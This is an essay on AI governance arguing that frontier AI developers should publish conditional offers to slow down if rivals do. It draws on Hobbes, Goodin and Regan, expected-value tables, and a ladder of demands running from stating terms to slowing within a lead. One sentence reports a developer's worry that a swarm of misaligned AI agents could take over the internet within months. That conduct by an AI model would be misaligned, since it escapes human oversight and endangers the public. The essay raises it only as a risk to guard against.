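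Supporters could try to attach a modest measure to a bill that the president needs, as the senators did with the antitrust exemption. A waiting period or a requirement to admit evaluators seems a better choice than a ban, because companies that have endorsed similar measures would find either one awkward to oppose. A reciprocal clause might also attract Republicans whose main concern is China.

If Trump blocks every limit, federal law may not change until his term ends in January 2029. If task length kept doubling every 3.6 months, the rate METR measured in November, AI models would by then be able to complete tasks about a hundred times longer than at the start of 2027.

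States can act sooner. California and New York already require frontier developers to publish safety information, and a state can make its law depend on what others do. Under the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, states have passed laws on presidential elections that take effect only when states with a majority of the electoral votes have joined. California could pass a waiting period that starts once New York enacts the same one, which would reduce the fear that companies would move from one state to the other. If California made its law depend on China instead, opponents could argue in court that it was interfering with the federal government's control of foreign policy.

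## What these designs allow others to demand of a developer

No law yet makes AI developers slow down together, so employees, customers, rivals and governments can only ask them to. Developers usually reply that they can't safely stop alone. Anthropic gave this reply in June 2026, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026).

That may be a good reason not to stop alone, but it is a poor reason not to offer to stop with others. The argument has five steps:

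1. A developer can't make its rivals stop.
2. It can make an offer that binds it only if they join.
3. If they refuse, the offer costs it little. If they accept, the developer gets the shared slowdown it says it would prefer.
4. A company that is helping to create a grave danger should take cheap steps that have a reasonable chance of reducing it.
5. Therefore "we could not stop alone" doesn't excuse a developer for failing to make the offer.

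Suppose four people find a man trapped under a car that takes three people to lift. Nobody can blame any one of them for not lifting it alone. But if all four just wait for the others, they have all done something wrong, because each could easily have said, "I'll lift if two of you will."

A developer that offers to slow down if others do takes on further duties, though the argument doesn't show that it must stop while it waits for an answer. By making the offer, the developer admits that a shared slowdown would be better than the race and names the obstacle to one. If it could help remove that obstacle with little sacrifice, it can't keep using the obstacle as an excuse. Once its rivals meet the condition, it has to slow down.

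A developer that thinks the danger is small can reject the fourth step, but it still owes others an explanation, because they would suffer much of the harm if it is wrong.

### Hobbes, Goodin and Regan on waiting for others

Hobbes (1651) considers what people owe one another when cooperation would be best but nobody else is cooperating. *Of Other Laws of Nature*, a chapter of *Leviathan*, describes rules that let people live in peace, such as keeping agreements and treating others as equals. Someone who followed these rules where nobody else did would "make himself a prey to others", so Hobbes doesn't think people must always act on them. But he thinks people must always want the rules to take effect and must make "an unfeigned and constant endeavour" to follow them. In his view, a person who has enough security that others will follow the rules, and still refuses to, is seeking war.

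On this view, a developer need not stop alone, but it must sincerely try to bring about a shared slowdown and join one that is secure. Hobbes thought mutual promises were invalid while either side had reason to fear that the other would break them, and that only a power able to punish both could remove this fear. His reasoning supports asking developers to help build inspection and enforcement, as well as to say they are willing to slow down.

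The political philosopher Robert Goodin deals directly with the excuse. Goodin (2012), in *Excused by the unwillingness of others?*, considers people who ought to do something together. If the others won't play their part, that excuses you from playing yours, but only if you would genuinely have played it had they been willing. When everyone is unwilling, they can't all use one another as an excuse. Applied to two developers, A and B, this gives four cases:

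| | B is willing | B is unwilling |
|---|---|---|
| **A is willing** | Neither can blame the other's unwillingness | A has an excuse and B doesn't |
| **A is unwilling** | B has an excuse and A doesn't | Neither has an excuse |

Two developers who are each willing to pause if the other does may still race because neither knows the other is willing. An offer would give them that information. If both are unwilling, each would have raced whatever the other did, so neither raced because of the other's attitude.

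A developer in a prisoner's dilemma seems to fail Goodin's test, since it would keep racing even if its rival stopped. But it might gladly sign a contract that penalised both of them for racing. Offering to sign one would show that it is willing to slow down on terms that also bind itself, which is probably as much as anyone can expect from a company that doesn't trust its own future managers.

The legal philosopher Donald Regan reached a similar conclusion from utilitarianism, the theory that people should do whatever has the best consequences. *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (Regan 1980) starts from two ideas that seem equally compelling. Each person should produce the best results possible in his or her circumstances, and each group should do the same in its own. In an assurance game, two developers can satisfy the first idea without satisfying the second. If both race, each is doing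 the best it can given the other's choice, yet they would do better as a group by slowing down.

Regan's answer is that each person should first find out who else is willing and able to cooperate, then do their part in the best plan for that group, given how everyone outside it will behave. Regan credits the economist Roy Harrod with much the same idea, including the warning that a plan must still be worthwhile when only some people take part. A slowdown by three labs would fail this test if a fourth lab took their place.

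The first step matters most here because a developer can't find out who is willing without asking, and a conditional offer is a way to ask. One critic thought Harrod's version was circular, since A's willingness may depend on B's and B's on A's. Regan argues over two difficult chapters that it isn't. Developers can avoid the problem more simply by signing one contract that takes effect for everyone at the same moment.

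Regan was mainly concerned with theory, and readers who reject utilitarianism may reject his conclusion. But Hobbes, who started from self-preservation, also required people to work towards cooperation before cooperating was safe.

### When a plan on paper counts as an alternative

Under the safe-escape condition, a developer can't use pressure as an excuse if it had a reasonable, safe alternative. A published design for a slowdown doesn't automatically provide one, because describing an alternative doesn't make it available. Five questions help to decide whether a particular design provides one.

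A developer can't choose an option that nobody has thought of, but by 2026 researchers had published designs for contracts, treaties, triggers and inspection methods in some detail. Scholars at the Internet Governance Project (IGP), who are sceptical of a pause, agree that knowing what to do isn't the obstacle.

*Can it be ready in time?* It has to be ready before the danger arrives. In September 2026 Amodei worried that a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months, which means by some point between March and September 2027. New monitoring chips would probably come too late, but evaluators could be working inside companies by then, since METR's team started at Anthropic within five weeks of Amodei's promise. A developer may also be partly responsible for a delay. The law often limits the defence of necessity for people who carelessly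 created their own emergency. Similarly, a company that refused to help pay for inspections in 2026 would be in a weaker position to complain in 2027 that there weren't any.

The Supreme Court's rule about escaped prisoners covers only legal alternatives, and a joint pause might break antitrust law. But companies can ask the government for permission to pause together or for a rule that binds them all.

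How much of a burden a company should accept in choosing an alternative depends on how much harm the alternative would prevent, so a burden that would be unreasonable for avoiding a minor nuisance may be reasonable for avoiding a catastrophe. Most of the burden of a conditional offer also arises only if rivals accept, and they would then bear similar burdens.

When a developer judges whether a conditional pause is likely enough to succeed, it may count its rivals' probable refusal but not its own reluctance, because being unlikely to perform a duty doesn't excuse anyone from it. Suppose four labs must all sign a contract and each has a 60 percent chance of doing so. An outsider would put the chance of success at 13 percent. A lab deciding whether to sign should use the chance that the other three will, which is 22 percent.

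The answers differ a lot between a first step and a full agreement:

| Option | Known | In time | Lawful | Tolerable cost | Likely enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer publishes an offer | Yes | Yes | Probably, if it addresses the government | Yes | Yes, unless the odds are tiny |
| Leading American labs all wait 60 days before using new models for AI research | Yes | Probably | Unclear without official approval | Probably | Unclear; their leaders have endorsed a slower pace |
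| The United States and China halt large training runs | Yes | Doubtful | Yes, by treaty | Disputed | No, on present evidence |

A developer can therefore say truthfully that a global halt isn't an option for it today, but it can already publish a conditional offer to pause. A joint pause by American labs would be harder to arrange than an offer but easier than a global halt.

### How low the odds can be

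Suppose a company loses 1 unit of value by making an offer that has a 2 percent chance of completing an agreement worth 100 units to other people. On average, the offer brings them 2 units, twice the company's loss. A company that cares about other people as much as itself should make the offer, even though it will fail 98 times out of 100.

| Chance of completing the agreement | Average benefit to others | Benefit minus cost |
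|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| 0.5 percent | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 percent | 1 | 0 |
| 2 percent | 2 | 1 |
| 10 percent | 10 | 9 |

The relevant figure is how much the offer raises the chance of an agreement. If an agreement has a 30 percent chance with the offer and a 28 percent chance without it, the offer adds 2 percentage points, not 30.

Whether a company should make the offer also depends on the other numbers. If the risk of lawsuits raises the cost from 1 to 5, the chance has to exceed 5 percent. A company that gives other people's interests half the weight of its own needs a chance above 2 percent, so it would be indifferent in the original example. But a company that is exposing people to danger arguably ought to give their interests extra weight. If it counts them double, it should make the offer at any chance above 0.5 percent. And if the agreement is worth more than 50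 to the company, a 2 percent chance justifies the offer on selfish grounds alone.

If there is also a 1 percent chance that the offer leads to a badly designed agreement, with a harm of 150 to other people, the average benefit falls from 2 to 0.5 and the offer is no longer worth making. The company should then improve its terms before publishing them.

Each refusal lowers the odds that the next offer will be accepted, but only slowly. Suppose it is equally likely that the rivals have a 4 percent chance of accepting each offer and that they would never accept one. The first offer then has a 2 percent chance of being accepted. After 12 refusals the next offer still has a 1.5 percent chance, and the chance doesn't drop below 1 percent until the 27th refusal. A company that asks once and gives up would have trouble claiming that the odds had become hopeless.

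Nobody knows the real figures, but the most a developer could lose by publishing its terms is probably very small compared with the value of a successful slowdown, if the developer is right about the danger. To justify not publishing, it would therefore need a strong reason to think that publishing had practically no chance of leading to a slowdown.

### A ladder of demands

Other people can ask more of a developer than an offer. The demands below run from cheap to costly.

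| Demand | What would satisfy it | What it costs if no rival joins |
|---|---|---|
| State its terms | A public promise to slow down if named rivals do | Staff time and legal advice |
| Fill in the blanks | A trigger, limits, checks, an end date and a judge | Some freedom to reinterpret the promise later |
| Fund verification | Money for inspection methods, and access for evaluators | The money, and some confidentiality |
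| Seek legal clearance | A request for official approval of a specific plan | Legal fees and management time |
| Sign a threshold contract | A signature that binds once enough rivals sign | Very little, since the contract never takes effect |
| Slow down within its lead | A delay shorter than its lead over the next developer | Part of that lead |

An even smaller demand is that a developer not obstruct others who try to slow down. In a talk at Stockholm University, Goodin argued that people have no general duty to help others do their duty, but arguably do have a duty to *let* them. A developer that won't join a slowdown could at least not lobby against public money for verification, and not hire away researchers from a lab that has paused. Goodin thinks this duty is owed mainly to the people the other party was supposed to protect, so a developer that ruins a rival's attempt to slow down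 mainly wrongs the public, not the rival.

AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks and scores AI companies' safety practices, has long recommended the first demand on the ladder. Some measures would be good if every frontier lab took them but burdensome and ineffective if only one did. The site advises each lab to commit to such measures on condition that the others do too, and to explain what assurance it would accept. It also advises labs to distinguish plans from binding commitments. Anthropic's June offer was closer to a plan, because its wording was "we expect that we would".

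A developer could fill in the blanks in a single paragraph. For example, Anthropic could promise to wait 60 days before using any new frontier model for AI research, starting on 1 March 2027, if OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI promised the same by 1 February. Evaluators inside each company would confirm that it was waiting. The promise would last a year, and a panel that none of the companies controlled would settle disputes. Two of Hobbes's rules are useful in drafting such terms. The first is that people who make peace shouldn't keep any right they would deny to the others, which a developer would break by exempting its own internal models. The second is that nobody is a fit judge in his own cause, which a developer would break by deciding for itself whether rivals had complied.

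The first five demands follow fairly directly from the argument about offers, because none of them makes a developer slow down while its rivals race. The demand to slow down within its lead does, so it needs a separate justification. A developer with a three-month lead could wait one month without falling behind anyone, so even if competition is the reason it can't stop, that doesn't explain why it can't wait that month. This demand applies only to the developer that is ahead, because a company in second place would fall further behind the first if it slowed down.

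Some people have gone straight to the strongest demand. After the September statements, David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said a failure to do so would prove that they were making "just another bid for regulatory capture", according to Berkowitz. It wouldn't prove that, because a company in an assurance game sincerely prefers a shared slowdown but still won't stop alone. The dare would be fairer if it concerned the first four demands, which a developer can meet without a partner. Others direct their demands at governments. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the launch of Team Human, a public movement that wants an international agreement to slow AI. Developers can't meet that demand by themselves, but they can publish the terms they would support.

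### If nobody can check

A developer may object that it can't promise to match a slowdown it can't verify. This is a sound objection to signing a contract that depends on finding hidden data centres in China, but a weak one to the first four demands. It also makes the demand to fund verification more urgent.

IGP goes further, arguing that powerful states wouldn't trust one another enough to stop or to open their software and hardware to inspection. It adds that even if inspectors could reliably catch a cheat, the states that had complied couldn't force a large state to stop, and that a system able to do so would require worldwide surveillance of computing. IGP also cites its own attempt to set up a neutral international body to identify the sources of cyberattacks, in which it found that the hard part was getting rival states to commit.

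That experience is a good reason to doubt a global moratorium, which is what IGP was criticising. It is a much weaker reason to doubt a 60-day wait among four American companies, because a single government can regulate all of them. If commitment is what's missing, the natural remedy is to ask for specific commitments. The objection therefore doesn't rule out a contract among American labs if evaluators can work inside all of them, but for now it still applies to a contract that needs China to join.

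### Legal and commercial risk

An offer to competitors can itself lead to an antitrust claim, so a developer's lawyers may advise it to say nothing. The developer's best course is to address the offer to the government, because American antitrust law generally protects companies that ask the government for a rule, even one that would restrict competition. A developer could publish the terms of a waiting period it would like regulators to impose or approve, and wait for clearance before signing anything with a rival. The antitrust objection therefore delays the threshold contract but doesn't remove any of the demands that come before it, and a developer that slows down alone hasn't made an agreement.

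The commercial risk is harder to assess. If a company promised to slow down, investors might sell its shares and customers might leave. The little evidence so far is mildly reassuring. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose on news of its training delay, having dipped below their initial price of $83 the week before. But investors might respond differently to a six-month slowdown.

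Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh the public interest against profit. So its directors would find it harder than most to argue that their duty to shareholders forbids a conditional offer to pause.

### Conditions that nobody can meet

A developer could satisfy the first two demands with an offer designed to fail. It might promise to stop once every AI company in the world had verifiably stopped, knowing that this would never happen. An offer made in good faith can also be unlikely to take effect if it has many conditions. If there are ten independent conditions and each has an 80 percent chance of being met, there is only an 11 percent chance that the developer will have to slow down.

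Hobbes held that people break a rule about intentions if their purpose is contrary to it, even when their conduct complies. A developer that offers to pause in the hope that rivals will refuse commits this kind of breach. Since outsiders can't see its purpose, they can judge the offer by its conditions instead. Each condition should be something that a named party could do by a named date. The developer should be ready to accept the same condition from a rival, and should help bring about any condition within its power. It could also publish its estimate of the chance that all the conditions will be met within a year, so that readers can tell whether the offer is likely to lead to a pause.

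A developer may set a difficult condition because it truly believes that a long slowdown is dangerous unless China joins. It can then make several offers of different sizes instead of one large offer that depends on every condition being met. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei's September essay already ranks international agreements by difficulty. He thinks a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible, an agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. A developer could attach a promise to each level, with a short pause if American rivals join and a longer one if China does.

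These checks make it more important to demand that a developer specify its conditions for pausing, because others can see that conditions are vague or impossible only once they are written down. But stating conditions no longer counts as proof of good faith by itself.

### A licence to race

A conditional offer could also make things worse. A developer might make one, wait for its rivals to refuse, and then race with a clear conscience. The offer might help it race by winning over regulators and attracting researchers who care about safety. Amodei says many of Anthropic's recruits joined because it was known for some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, so that those companies will adopt the practice too. This may well spread the practice, but it also brings talented people to a company that is advancing the frontier. Karpf points out that Anthropic,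 while calling for a slower race, was boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion.

In Goodin's account, others' refusal to cooperate excuses a participant from doing their part in a joint project only while that participant remains willing to do it. It doesn't excuse a developer for weak security, careless testing, or going faster than competition requires. If rivals release a better model every four months and a developer releases one every two, pressure from rivals explains at most half of its releases.

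A developer that chooses to lead needs a different defence. Amodei argues that a leading company can pull the others towards safer practices, in what he calls a "Race to the Top", though he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. This defence depends on whether leading does more good than harm, not on whether rivals were willing to stop. There is some evidence for it. Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow Anthropic's example, and OpenAI later announced assessments of its own. It is harder to measure how much Anthropic's progress has pushed OpenAI and Google to move faster, and the defence fails if that effect outweighs the safety benefits.

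Woodard (2003), in *Group-Based Reasons for Action*, gives grounds for thinking that a developer still has a reason not to race after all the others have refused to stop. Contrary to the usual view, he argues that people can have a reason to play their part in a group's best plan even when too few others are willing to play theirs. His example, borrowed from Bernard Williams, is George, a newly qualified chemist with a family to support, whose only job offer is in chemical weapons research. If George refuses, someone equally capable will take the job. Woodard thinks George still has a reason to refuse, because refusing is his part in the best thing chemists could do together, which is to stop such research.

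Woodard doesn't think this reason is always decisive. It can conflict with George's reasons as an individual, which may be stronger. A developer could likewise decide, after its offer has failed, that stopping alone would only help someone worse. But it should treat continuing as a real loss and keep looking for a way out. People who find George's refusal pointless will disagree and think that a developer who has made a sincere offer need do nothing more until a rival replies.

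The risk that an offer gives a developer an excuse to race is a reason not to treat the offer as proof of good faith. It is only a weak reason to stop asking for offers, since developers raced without them too. All six demands still apply, and this risk strengthens the case for the last one, because a developer that slows down within its lead shows that its offer isn't a cover for speed. A developer could also promise in its offer that, while the offer remained open, it would not shorten the gap between its own models unless a rival did so first, and that it would report every six months on who had replied.

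### Harm from slowing down

A slowdown might do harm even if everyone kept to it, because it could delay cures. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and he writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. The people harmed by such a delay are easy to overlook because nobody can name them in advance.

A rough calculation can compare the deaths a delay would cause with those it might prevent. If advanced AI would save 10 million lives a year, a six-month delay would mean 5 million more deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, a 0.06 percentage point reduction in the chance of a disaster that killed everyone would save about as many lives on average. The delay is therefore worth accepting for someone who thinks the risk is several percent and that six months of safety work would remove even a fiftieth of it, but not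 for someone who thinks such a disaster is practically impossible, unless the delay would also prevent smaller disasters.

Helping worse actors is a more serious problem, because it could increase the risk that the slowdown is meant to reduce. Conditional terms solve part of this problem, since nobody slows down until the named rivals do, but members still have to keep their slowdown shorter than their lead over developers outside the agreement. Amodei argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. That is plausible for a waiting period of a few weeks, but much less so for a halt of several years.

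In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) called voluntary steps by companies a "no-brainer" but was more cautious about government action, because rules can destroy economic value, backfire, or coerce people who doubt the danger and might be right. He wanted stronger evidence before supporting stronger measures, and by September he thought events had provided some. A conditional offer fits his earlier caution because it coerces nobody. A law that imposed the same slowdown on unwilling companies would need more evidence.

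This objection barely applies to the first four demands, since stating terms, paying for inspectors and asking for legal advice don't delay any cures. Nor does it defeat the threshold contract if the contract is short, covers the developers most likely to take the lead, and lets its members resume when an outsider catches up. The objection is strongest against slowing down within a lead, because a developer can overestimate its lead and discover the mistake only after a rival has passed it. A cautious developer would therefore use only part of the lead it thinks it has. A developer that believes any slowdown would do more harm than good can still meet the first demand honestly by saying that it would not slow down on any terms and explaining why.
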